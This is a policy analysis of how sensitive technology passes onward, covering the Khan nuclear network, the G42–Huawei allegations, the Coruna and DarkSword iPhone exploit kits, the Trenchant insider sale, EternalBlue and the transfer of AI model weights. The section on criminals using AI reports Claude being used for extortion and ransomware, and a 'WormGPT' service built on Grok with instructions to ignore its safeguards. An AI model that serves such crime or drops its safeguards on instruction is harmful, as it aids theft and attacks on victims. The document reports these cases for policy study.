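Pakistan's help to Iran is harder to explain. One theory, that the two countries shared an interest in opposing the Soviet presence in Afghanistan, could at most explain earlier contacts, because the Soviet army left in 1989 and the sale of the two containers took place in 1994 and 1995. Other analysts have suggested that Pakistan wanted to keep Iran from moving closer to India, or to reassure Iran that Pakistan's bomb was meant for India. There may also have been no national strategy, and the network may simply have had surplus equipment to sell.

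Rivalry between Pakistani institutions may also have contributed. Pakistan bought Chinese missiles through the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission's connections, while Khan's competing laboratory dealt with North Korea. An institution can make a deal to gain a larger budget or more prestige, whether or not the country as a whole benefits.

### Why they hold back

A supplier that depends on a powerful partner risks losing more from a sale than it gains. In 1987 Iran used Chinese Silkworm missiles to hit an American-owned tanker and an American-registered one in Kuwaiti waters. The Reagan administration responded by curbing some high-technology exports to China, according to The New York Times' *How China’s weapons transfers to Iran Have evolved over decades*. China denied selling arms directly to Iran but said it would do more to stop its weapons from getting there through intermediaries. Braun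 and Chyba nonetheless list China among the later contributors to Iran's missile programme.

Sanctions are less of a threat to a country that is already isolated. The United States sanctioned Khan's laboratory and a North Korean trading company over their missile dealings, but North Korea had little trade with America to lose. Sanctions can also work on countries that receive the technology. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme after years of negotiations about lifting the sanctions against it.

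A supplier might also worry that its customer will use the technology against it. This risk did not prevent the Pakistani sales to Iran, although Braun and Chyba believe that Iran's leaders may have wanted nuclear weapons partly because of Pakistan. China had less to fear from distant customers. During the Iran–Iraq War, it sold arms to Iran and even more to Iraq, and the two armies fought each other with the same Chinese weapons.

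### Competition among suppliers

Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) is one of the main studies of whether outside help spreads nuclear weapons. According to Nicholas Miller's summary in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Kroenig found that states are more likely to pursue or acquire the bomb if they receive sensitive nuclear assistance, meaning help with the parts of a nuclear programme closest to weapons, such as enrichment. Causation can run in both directions, since the help makes a bomb easier to build and a government that already wants one is more likely to ask for help.

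Eliza Gheorghe argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) that suppliers compete for market share, which lets a buyer play them off against each other for a lower price, a larger reactor or looser conditions. A seller that insists on strict inspections may lose the contract to one that does not.

She illustrates the buyer's advantage with a formula. If a buyer has n possible suppliers and sets r of them against each other at a time, it can form n!/(r!(n − r)!) different groups of bidders. With four bidders at a time, ten suppliers give 10!/(4! × 6!) = 210 groups, while five suppliers give only 5. The formula shows how quickly the buyer's options multiply, but it is of little use for predicting the price or terms the buyer will get, and two eager sellers may be enough to loosen the conditions.

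Gheorghe argues that the great powers can restrain this competition by organising the suppliers into a cartel. The United States and the Soviet Union began doing so in 1975 by working together to create the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group restricted sales of enrichment plants and of reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, and tightened the terms for selling reactors. Gheorghe expects a cartel to work best when one great power dominates and worst when several compete intensely, because rivals have reasons to undermine each other's controls.

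To test this, she identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants, using documents from twenty archives and dozens of interviews. She then compared the number of suppliers and sales with the number of new nuclear-armed states in three periods:

| Period | Great-power relations | New nuclear-armed states | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
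| 1945–74 | Intense rivalry between two superpowers | 7 | About 4 years |
| 1975–90 | Milder rivalry between two superpowers | 2 | 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | One dominant power | 1, while South Africa disarmed | 24 years |

The pattern fits Gheorghe's theory, but there are only ten cases, and other things changed over the same decades. The early total also includes the United States and Britain, which Gheorghe does not list among the countries whose weapons programmes benefited from the nuclear market. Without them, the early total falls from seven to five. New nuclear states still appeared less often after 1975, but the drop is smaller.

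Second-tier suppliers are a problem for any cartel because they can sell what its members have agreed to withhold. Gheorghe's count of sales doesn't measure the size of this problem because it covers only whole facilities sold with a government's approval. It leaves out smuggling and component parts, which made up most of Khan's business. Some trade may therefore have moved into channels she did not count. If so, it produced few new nuclear-armed states, and Gheorghe considers the black market much less robust than the legal one.

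This may not last, according to her theory. She expects nuclear weapons to spread faster as the world moves from one dominant power to several, because the great powers will find it harder to agree on what their suppliers may sell.

### Why so few states have the bomb

Only ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people expected early in the Cold War. Miller argues that peaceful nuclear technology, at least, contributed less to the spread of these weapons than most experts assumed. He lists 28 countries, including Japan, Sweden and both German states, that had a power reactor in operation or under construction by 2009 but never pursued a bomb.

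Miller also identifies 17 countries that pursued nuclear weapons after 1954, when the first power reactor went into service. Ten of them had an energy programme at some point during the pursuit, but only five had started the energy programme first. Only Argentina had a power reactor running before the pursuit began, and scholars disagree about whether it ever meant to build a bomb. In Miller's statistical comparisons, countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to start a weapons programme or, having started one, to succeed.

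Miller argues that reactors give a weapons programme a technical advantage, but that the politics surrounding them offset it. A country that buys reactors attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, which makes a secret weapons project easier to detect. It also becomes vulnerable to sanctions, because most reactors need imported fuel. When Miller wrote, only twelve countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 generated nuclear power.

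Miller's result is compatible with Kroenig's because the two studied different things. Selling a power reactor does not by itself give the buyer a way to extract plutonium or enrich uranium. In the 1970s the United States intervened against proposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, and in every case it stopped the export at least partly or secured tighter safeguards. Miller's finding therefore comes from a market in which governments were already restricting the most dangerous items, and it does not show that they could safely have sold everything.

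Suppliers of AI chips, like suppliers of reactors, keep influence over recipients because data centres go on needing repairs and updates, but developers do not keep the same influence over recipients of model weights.

Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing in Proliferation*, challenged the alarm over proliferation rings more directly. After a technical review, he concluded that Iran, North Korea and Libya had been unable to cut their development times significantly. The recipients lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing the work and can't easily write down. Braun and Chyba, by contrast, had argued that outside help was shortening these programmes, and suggested that North Korea was on course to develop enrichment in half the time other developing countries had needed.

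Montgomery's argument appears stronger than Braun and Chyba's for the period he studied. Their claim about North Korea was based on a CIA forecast of when its plant might be ready, not on a working plant. Their own dates for Iran also weaken their argument. Iran received the Pakistani containers in 1994 and 1995 but first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge at Natanz in June 2003. Pakistan took only slightly longer to go from Khan's return to producing highly enriched uranium, a much more advanced stage. Iran may have moved slowly for political reasons, but its purchases had not given it a quick route to a bomb.

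The dispute also affects what governments should do. In *Ringing In Proliferation*, Montgomery recommends using a mixture of benefits and credible threats on the central suppliers, especially Pakistan, because the networks consisted of a few such suppliers and their customers. He opposes the view that only aggressive export controls or regime change can stop determined buyers. Braun and Chyba also wanted to shut down the existing networks, but they doubted that this would be enough once more countries learned to make the technology themselves. Montgomery's approach is most useful while customers still depend on the central supplier's help, and it could not recover a weapon design that someone had already copied.

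### G42 and Huawei

The closest known parallel in AI involves G42, the UAE's leading AI company. In 2022, American spy agencies obtained intelligence indicating that G42 had provided technology that China used to extend the range of air-to-air missiles fired by its fighter jets, according to the Financial Times article *China used Emirati tech to upgrade missiles, Biden spies claimed* (Sevastopulo, 2025). G42 has unusually close links to the state because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser.

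Six anonymous sources familiar with the intelligence described the main allegation, but fewer gave the important details. Two said the technology went to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company under American sanctions. Two identified the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17, and two said the technology included software for optimising the missiles' flight. These accounts are good evidence that American agencies held this intelligence, but weaker evidence that it was correct.

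G42 called the allegations "false and defamatory" and questioned the motives of the people behind them. It said the idea that it had leaked technology to Huawei while Huawei was its supplier was "factually baseless". Huawei said the claim was "entirely untrue" and denied that any technology from G42 had been used in this way.

The intelligence worried many American officials, though a few interpreted it more cautiously. They disagreed about whether G42 had known that the Chinese military would benefit. Sevastopulo could not establish whether the company had. William Burns, then director of the CIA, declined to comment.

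Other publications repeated the story without independently confirming it. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, says Huawei received the technology and passed it to the military. But it acknowledges that G42's involvement is unconfirmed.

### Was it controlled, American or AI?

None of the published accounts traces the technology to an American supplier. If G42 developed the software itself, giving it to Huawei would have been a first transfer from the UAE, and onward transfer would have begun only when Huawei gave it to the military. If G42 had obtained the software from an American partner, giving it to Huawei would already have been an onward transfer. American intelligence believed that China was trying to use its relationship with G42 to reach American technology and AI research, according to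 NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, relaying a 2026 Wall Street Journal report.

The legality of the transfer is just as uncertain. Sevastopulo found no evidence that it would have broken any law. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* treats the technology as dual-use, but a program can have dual uses without being on a control list. A program written for missiles might count as "specially designed or modified" for a listed weapon, while a general tool for calculating efficient flight paths might not.

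It isn't clear that the software used AI. Engineers can optimise a flight path with machine learning or with much older numerical methods. G42 is an AI company, but it also works in aeronautics and satellite technology. The case is therefore better evidence of suspicion about an AI company than of the spread of an AI capability.

The reports also do not show how much the technology improved the missiles. The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025) quotes a former senior CIA expert on the Chinese military, who said that China had spent the 2010s building missiles, including the PL-15 and PL-17, with longer ranges than their American equivalents. China therefore already had a strong programme of its own before the 2022 intelligence, and the software could at most have added to it.

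Pakistan also uses the PL-15 and claims to have shot down an Indian aircraft with one in May 2025. India recovered an intact missile, and its defence research organisation is reportedly using aspects of the design in India's own Astra missile. If so, Chinese technology has reached India through Pakistan without Chinese or Pakistani consent. But no published evidence shows that the missiles sold to Pakistan contained the software attributed to G42.

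### What Washington demanded

The Biden administration used access to American technology to pull G42 away from China. It sent senior officials to tell Sheikh Tahnoon that the UAE had to choose between the United States and China for its AI industry. The Week reports that Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned senior Emirati officials that it was "one strike and you're out".

In December 2023 G42 announced that it would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, explained, "We cannot work with both sides" (Fortune, 2023). The following month a congressman sent lawmakers a letter about the company's links to Huawei and other blacklisted Chinese companies. G42 replied that partnerships with some Chinese entities were standard practice among global technology companies and that it complied with all applicable laws (The National, 2024).

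Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024 after consulting the U.S. and UAE governments. According to Fortune (2024), White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra welcomed the deal because it had pushed Huawei out. NDTV reports that G42 also removed Huawei equipment from its systems and agreed to outside compliance checks. The United States could obtain these concessions because G42 wanted Nvidia's most advanced chips. In Gheorghe's terms, the UAE had more than one supplier to choose from, but China could not match the American offer.

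These measures could reduce the chance of a later transfer, but they could not recover software that had already gone to China. American officials remained divided about whether to trust the company. Supporters of cooperation thought it would draw an important ally closer, while opponents feared the United States was giving away a major technological advantage. The supporters have since prevailed. In July 2026, the Trump administration allowed G42 to buy American chips freely for at least nine months, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

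## Passage to non-state actors

Restricted technology can reach a private person or group in four ways. A state can provide it, an insider can sell it, or someone can steal or capture it, or publish it. These ways can combine, since an insider usually has to steal a file before selling it, and the buyer may later post it online.

A government can most easily deter a state from giving technology away, because a state has territory, armed forces and trade to lose. It can threaten an insider with prison, but the threat works only on someone who expects to be caught. Theft is harder to deter because the holder never chose to transfer the technology. Michael Levi, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations about nuclear terrorism, therefore treats security breaches separately from authorised transfers and looks for ways to encourage states to guard their weapons better. A government that wants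 to prevent publication must deter the publisher beforehand, because once the file is public anyone can download it without dealing with a supplier.

The best recent evidence on these routes comes from hacking tools, which, like model weights, are files that a holder can pass on and still keep.

### Coruna

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to gain access its maker never intended. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits that could take over an iPhone when its owner opened a web page. It worked on versions of Apple's operating system, iOS, released between September 2019 and December 2023. Google saw three different users during 2025:

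| When Google saw it | User | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| February | A customer of an unnamed surveillance company | A small number of chosen people |
| Summer | UNC6353, a suspected Russian espionage group | Selected visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites |
| End of the year | UNC6691, a criminal group operating from China | Any visitor to its fake financial websites with a vulnerable iPhone |

When Google first captured part of the kit in February 2025, the first exploit it recovered worked only on phones whose owners had not installed updates, because Apple had fixed the underlying flaw in January 2024.

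In the summer, UNC6353 hid the same kit on Ukrainian websites, from industrial equipment suppliers to local services. It attacked only certain iPhone users in one area. Google alerted Ukraine's computer emergency team and helped it clean up the sites. By contrast, the criminals' websites, many posing as cryptocurrency or other financial services, attacked visitors anywhere in the world. Once inside a phone, their software looked for bank details and the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets. Google noted that this was quite different from what a surveillance company's software normally does.

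Google says it is unclear how the kit moved between these users, though it suspects an active market in "second hand" exploits. Nobody has publicly identified a seller. The three users may not have obtained the kit in the order in which Google saw them, and one broker could have supplied them all.

The criminals probably got the kit from someone with access to the developer's own files. They had all of it, including a debug version of the kind developers use for testing, whereas Google recovered only parts of it from the first two campaigns. It therefore seems unlikely that they copied it from an earlier attack. Other later users might have done so, because the kit has to send its exploits to the victim's phone, where an observer can capture them.

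### The suspected American origin

The phone-security company iVerify (2026) said it had "some evidence" that Coruna was a leaked American government tool, citing its resemblance to earlier tools from hackers linked to the United States. On the same day, iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) stated without qualification that the United States had built Coruna.

The Russian security company Kaspersky (2026) found that one of Coruna's exploits is an updated version of one used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign it discovered in 2023. The company is confident that the same author wrote the exploits that Coruna and Triangulation used against the core of the iPhone's operating system. Kaspersky was a target of Triangulation. According to PC Gamer's *iOS exploit kit Coruna may have begun life*, the Russian government blamed the American National Security Agency (NSA) for the campaign,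 and the United States has neither confirmed nor denied involvement.

An American origin is therefore plausible but unproven. Kaspersky's finding traces to the United States only if Russia's accusation is correct. Google does not name the maker. It says the developers wrote their notes in native English, but that would also fit several other governments and many private companies.

Who built Coruna affects where onward transfer began. If an American agency built it, the surveillance company or its customer was already passing on or using the agency's tool. If the surveillance company built it, the sale to its customer was the first transfer, and onward transfer began only when the kit passed from that customer to someone else.

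### DarkSword

A second iPhone kit, DarkSword, spread to several users within months. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), an unidentified group used it against people in Saudi Arabia in early November 2025. Later that month, Google found it in Turkey in activity associated with PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company. A different PARS Defense customer used it in Malaysia in January 2026. UNC6353, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna, was using DarkSword against Ukrainians by December 2025.

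The code contains signs that these users had acquired the kit rather than written it. UNC6353 left a comment in Russian suggesting that it did not know whether one of the steps was still necessary. Its copy also supported fewer versions of iOS than copies others had used earlier. iVerify (2026) noticed that the instructions for deploying the kit were in English and concluded that the operator and the developer were probably different.

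Researchers disclosed DarkSword on March 18, 2026, and a newer version appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, according to Help Net Security's *An Instagram ad was all it took* (2026). After that, criminals no longer needed a broker. Jacobs's *New iPhone spyware Darksword spread through hacked websites, putting millions at risk* reports that Apple had already fixed all the flaws, but that researchers estimated 220 to 270 million iPhones were still running older software.

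By November, criminals using Coruna or DarkSword accounted for about 75% of the infections iVerify detected, and commercial spyware for the other 25%. *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports a rate of 1.07 infections per 1,000 consumer scans. iVerify would say only that it had scanned hundreds of thousands of consumer devices, which implies perhaps a few hundred infections. The company sells protection against such attacks, and people who suspect a problem may be more likely to run a scan.

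Other researchers have found large criminal campaigns without relying on iVerify's scans. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to one operation that used exploits from both families against people in over 47 countries. The operators had not written the kits. They bought ordinary online advertisements, and opening the page behind one was enough to infect a vulnerable phone.

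### An insider at Trenchant

In the Trenchant case, unlike the Coruna case, court records identify the person who passed on the technology. Trenchant, part of the American defence contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools only for the American government and its allies. Peter Williams, an Australian who became its general manager, admitted stealing eight components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker. In February 2026, a court sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

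Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports that Williams copied the files to a portable drive because Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection. He approached the broker, Operation Zero, under a false name in April 2022 and signed a first contract worth about $240,000. Some of his contracts also promised payments for keeping the tools working after the sale. The contracts promised him more than $4 million in total, though the court documents confirm only about $1.3 million in payments.

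Williams stole the tools himself, so his sales to the broker Operation Zero were the first onward transfers. The Treasury Department says Operation Zero then sold the stolen tools on to "at least one unauthorized user", whom it has not named, MeriTalk reports. After discovering that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, Williams sold the Russians at least one more tool.

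The threat of prison did little to restrain Williams. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker was selling one of its components, it put him in charge of the internal inquiry. In June 2025 he signed a new contract worth $500,000, days before meeting the FBI to discuss the theft. His sentence may deter other insiders, but American prosecutors have less power over his buyer, Operation Zero, in St Petersburg. The Treasury could only impose sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner and several associates, including a suspected member of the Trickbot ransomware gang.

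The court records do not describe the stolen tools in any detail, so they do not show whether any became part of Coruna or DarkSword.

### EternalBlue

The NSA built EternalBlue to break into computers running Microsoft Windows and used it for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw it exploited. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue, tried to sell it and then published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many organisations had not installed it.

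WannaCry, a program that locked users' files and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to spread around the world in May 2017 and disrupted hospitals across England. NotPetya also used it in June and caused billions of dollars in damage. iVerify notes that criminals added EternalBlue to Retefe, a program for stealing from bank accounts, later that year.

The American government later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. A non-state group had therefore passed an American weapon to two hostile states as well as to criminals. The United States could have threatened North Korea or Russia over the attacks, but neither had needed to ask anyone for the exploit because it had been published. The Shadow Brokers, who published it, have never been publicly identified, so the United States had nobody to punish for the release.

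### Iran and the Houthis

Iran's support for the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, is a clear case of a state supplying a non-state actor. The Houthis also captured missiles from the Yemeni army when they took the capital in 2014 and 2015. But the United Nations Panel of Experts on Yemen reported in January 2018 that missile remnants and drones it examined were of Iranian origin and had entered Yemen after the Security Council imposed an arms embargo on the Houthis in 2015.

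The UN panel concluded that Iran had failed to prevent the supply of arms to the Houthis, but not that the Iranian government had ordered it. Iran denies arming the group. Later evidence supports direct Iranian involvement. In January 2024, American forces boarded a boat near Somalia and found Iranian-made parts for ballistic and anti-ship missiles bound for Yemen. That autumn, the panel reported that outside support, including from Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had turned the Houthis from a local armed group into a powerful military organisation.

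Some of this was onward transfer. The panel identified one missile as a lighter version of Iran's Qiam-1, which descends from the Soviet Scud. The Scud design had passed through Egypt, North Korea and Iran before it reached the Houthis.

Investigators could trace these weapons because their wreckage contained recognisable parts, but tracing them did not stop the supply. After the Houthis attacked shipping in the Red Sea, American and British strikes in 2024 hit Yemen, not Iran. By then Iran had been publicly named as the source for six years, and it had apparently judged the consequences bearable.

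### Why states might not arm terrorists with nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons may be different because the retaliation would be much worse. Lieber and Press (2013) argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that a state would not secretly give a bomb to a terrorist group, because it could not expect to stay anonymous after an attack.

Lieber and Press (2013) argue in *The Sham of All Fears* that using terrorists to attack an enemy makes sense only for a leader who fears retaliation and thinks the terrorists will hide his role. A leader who did not fear retaliation could attack directly.

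Victims usually find out who attacked them. Investigators identified the group behind about 73% of terrorist attacks that killed at least 100 people. In the United States and the territory of its major allies, they did so for 36 of 37 attacks (97%) that killed ten or more. The rate rises with the number of deaths because governments devote more effort to the worst attacks. Lieber and Press think most of these identifications come from intercepted messages, informants and ordinary police work, so investigators would not need to match radioactive debris to a particular reactor to succeed.

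Investigators would then have to connect the group to its sponsor. A state handing over a nuclear weapon would want a group it had worked with for years, but such relationships are well known. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* argues, for example, that Pakistan would hardly entrust its survival to Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors. In 2013 Pakistan was also the only country on the paper's list of terrorist sponsors that had nuclear weapons or enough material to build one.

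The figures support the first step of the investigation, identifying the group, better than the second, identifying a state behind it. They concern conventional attacks and measure only how often investigators identified the group. The second step depends on there being few suspects.

A reader of their summary asked whether a government could escape punishment by blaming a semi-independent part of its security services. Press replied that no sane leader would stake his country on his enemies believing that story. He accepted that a rogue commander might obtain a bomb if a government collapsed, but said the article assessed only intentional transfers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) also distinguished a deliberate handoff from the wider danger of nuclear terrorism.

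### Does the argument work for AI?

The supplier's risk of retaliation is the product of three probabilities: that investigators identify the attacker, that they trace the technology to the supplier, and that the victim retaliates. If these are 97%, 90% and 95% for a nuclear attack, the supplier faces an 83% chance of retaliation. For an AI-assisted data theft, they might be 50%, 10% and 10%, which gives 0.5%. All of these inputs except the 97% are illustrative, but they show how quickly deterrence weakens when several of these steps are uncertain.

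Investigators can sometimes use records to trace chips or network access back to a supplier, but copied weights are much harder to trace. An investigator who recovers them might recognise the model but could not tell which of its holders had passed it on. Often there would be no weights to recover, because a fraudulent email or a piece of malicious code does not have to contain any part of the model used to help write it.

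The supplier would also lose more control over a model than over a bomb. A terrorist group can use a bomb only once, but it can keep using a model, copy it for others and turn it against the state that supplied it. This gives states a reason to hold back even if they expect to stay anonymous. A state could reduce the risk by providing access instead of weights, but that would leave records of its involvement. The loss of control matters more when nobody intended a transfer, a case that Lieber and Press set aside. Williams stole eight components, which showed how much one trusted employee could move without any state's consent.

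Exposure to retaliation is the part of the nuclear argument that applies least well to AI. Victims would respond to most AI-assisted crime with arrests or sanctions, not military force, and Iran kept supplying the Houthis even when missiles were involved. If a state gave a group an AI system that helped it kill thousands of people, the victim would try very hard to find the source, and the nuclear argument would apply more fully. But unlike with a nuclear bomb, investigators would still have to prove that the AI had made a difference.

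The argument applies least to private suppliers. A company that lawfully publishes a model's weights has no need to hide its role. A broker such as Operation Zero has no territory to attack, and its home government may be one of its customers.

### Criminals and armed groups using AI

Criminals already use AI models, but the public cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly involve ordinary commercial services. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Another had used it to develop ransomware, which he sold to other criminals for $400 to $1,200. Both used Claude through accounts that Anthropic could close.

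Criminals also resell access to models under other names. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots sold to criminals as versions of "WormGPT". One ran on xAI's commercial model Grok, with instructions to ignore its safeguards. The other appeared to run on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral. The Grok-based chatbot was an onward transfer of access, because its seller passed on a service that xAI had not agreed to provide for crime. Mistral had already released Mixtral's weights to the public, so using them required no such transfer.

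The Coruna criminals may also have had help from AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group found messages in their software that included emojis and read as if a language model had written them. The messages were in the criminals' own additions to the kit, not in the exploits they had obtained, and Google did not identify the model.

The evidence on armed groups mainly concerns propaganda. The Associated Press reported in December 2025 that the Islamic State group had used AI to imitate its leaders' voices and translate its messages, but that more sophisticated uses remained largely an aspiration. Voice imitation and translation need only widely available tools, so they provide little evidence of whether the group could obtain a restricted model or use one for a serious attack.

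None of the models identified in these cases needed an American export licence. Claude and Grok were on general sale, and Mixtral was free to download. The companies' rules prohibited much of what the criminals did, but those rules are not export controls. The United States never enforced its control on closed weights, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's newest models came after all of these cases.

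There is also no public case of a state giving a controlled model to an armed group, or of criminals obtaining a controlled model's stolen weights. This offers limited reassurance, because most of the evidence comes from companies monitoring their own services, and they cannot monitor a copied model running elsewhere.

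## Whether a further recipient can use what it gets

A group that bought smuggled chips or a stolen model would still have to get them working. Absorption is a recipient's ability to turn technology into a working capability, and it can vary widely among recipients of the same goods. Onward transfer to a recipient that cannot absorb the technology adds little immediate danger, but that recipient may later learn to use it or pass it to someone more skilled.

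### Skill that nobody writes down

Montgomery argued that Khan's customers lacked tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to put into words. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not explain how they do it. Explicit knowledge can be recorded in a document or computer file, so a spy can copy it. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that building a nuclear weapon depends heavily on tacit knowledge, even though much of the physics is public.

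A later version of their study, a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, begins with the first bomb. Los Alamos, the American wartime weapons laboratory, was originally planned for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Physicists already understood most of the relevant theory in 1943, but they had badly underestimated how much engineering the bomb would require.

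Countries that tried to copy the American bomb also struggled. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description of it in 1945. Soviet scientists had Stalin's full support and still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, recalled that they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Britain had documents and more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, but its copy took five years. None of those scientists knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode, and the team filled gaps in the explosive charges with adhesive tape.

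Iraq tried to overcome these problems by buying technology. Before the 1991 Gulf War it acquired vacuum furnaces, a press suitable for shaping explosives, high-speed measuring instruments and computer programs relevant to weapons design. It still had no bomb by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled staff and partly because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981.

These histories probably overstate how hard the design work was, because each programme also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes years however good the designers are. Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, so the need for tacit knowledge delayed these states but did not stop them. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former weapons-laboratory staff, some of whom had reason to stress the need for practical experience because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing.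 In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that people willing to take short cuts might assemble a crude device reasonably quickly.

### Money and organisation

A recipient with skilled engineers may still be unable to pay for a technology or reorganise itself to use it. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that a state or armed group needs both the money to buy or build a military innovation and the capacity to change its recruiting, training or operations to suit it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. A review of the book, Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, describes how he applies the theory to several innovations, including these:

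| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carrier warfare | A great deal | A great deal | Most countries preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles |
| Nuclear weapons | A great deal, but less over time | Little | A few states built them; many that could have done so relied on the United States |
| Suicide bombing | Little | A great deal | Al-Qaeda adopted it; the older Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA did not |

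A country needs a large and skilled organisation to develop a nuclear bomb, as the history of Los Alamos shows. Horowitz's low organisational barrier for nuclear weapons is largely compatible with that history because it mostly concerns a later stage, when armed forces adopt the weapon. They can gain a powerful threat from even a crude bomb without changing much about how they fight.

The evidence on suicide bombing is more disputed. Horowitz uses a terrorist group's age to measure its flexibility, but critics writing for H-Diplo | ISSF, a forum for scholars of international relations, argue that the group's size would be a better measure.

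AI belongs in different rows of this table depending on how it is used. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares it to electricity or the combustion engine, which made many different things possible, rather than to a particular weapon. An armed group can use a model to translate propaganda at almost no cost and without changing how the group operates, but an air force that wants AI to choose targets has to change its operations much more.

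### Libya's centrifuges

Libya never turned the centrifuge technology it bought from the Khan network into a working enrichment plant. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, quotes Khan as saying that the Libyans and Iranians "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

Khan had a motive to say this, because it made his sales look less dangerous. But Montgomery gives other reasons to believe it. The stolen plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they described a design that Urenco had already abandoned. They did not explain why Urenco's engineers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Some of the parts that Khan's customers received were used or broken.

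Even so, Libya is an imperfect test of absorption, because it could not have installed the components that authorities seized on the way, however skilled it was. Montgomery adds that Libya may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip, in which case it had less reason to hurry.

North Korea is a useful comparison because it dealt with the same supplier. It chose the better of Pakistan's two centrifuge designs and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. The contrast suggests that the recipient's own industry and determination mattered a great deal, though it does not show how much each contributed.

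Montgomery argues that Khan's technology even slowed some programmes down. He cites an estimate that Pakistan needed six years to complete its centrifuge design, compared with an average of two years for simpler machines that countries developed themselves. Pakistan had planned a simpler machine before it switched to Khan's plans. On this evidence, a bad design can delay a recipient by years, though a recipient of a good one might do much better.

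### A finished model is easier to use than a blueprint

Montgomery expects AI to face the same barriers as earlier technologies. But he mainly discusses AI's use in detecting nuclear programmes, which offers little evidence about whether someone who obtains a copied model could use it.

A further recipient of model weights would probably have an easier time than Khan's customers did. Engineers with a centrifuge blueprint still have to build the centrifuge, whereas model weights are the finished product. As MacKenzie and Spinardi observe in their chapter, copying a computer program is much easier than writing it. The recipient needs suitable chips and someone who can set up the software, but does not have to learn how the developer trained the model.

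The nuclear experience is more relevant if the recipient wants to train a new model. Its engineers have to choose and clean the data, keep thousands of chips working together and notice when a training run is going wrong. A written guide helps with all of this, but people who have already done it are likely to make fewer expensive mistakes.

### Thirteen chips or forty thousand

The hardware requirements differ just as sharply. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, take up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a recipient needs at least 13 chips to load the whole model (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5).

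Sixteen chips, or two standard servers, would be more practical, because the chips also need memory for the text they are processing. The weights would fit on 7 chips if stored at half a byte per parameter, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat, but would need 25 at two bytes per parameter. A user could also manage with fewer chips by keeping much of the model in a server's ordinary memory, but the model would run far more slowly.

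Training a model can require thousands of times as much hardware. Consider a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold in the abandoned American control on model weights. At 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of its maximum speed on 16-bit numbers, an H100 completes about 1.25 × 10²² operations in a year. The training run therefore takes 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.25 × 10²², or about 40,000 H100-years. The recipient can use more chips for less time:

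| H100s working together | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 757 (the most an operator can rent to Chinese companies below the licensing threshold) | About 53 years |
| 10,000 | 4 years |
| 40,000 | 1 year |
| 160,000 | 3 months |

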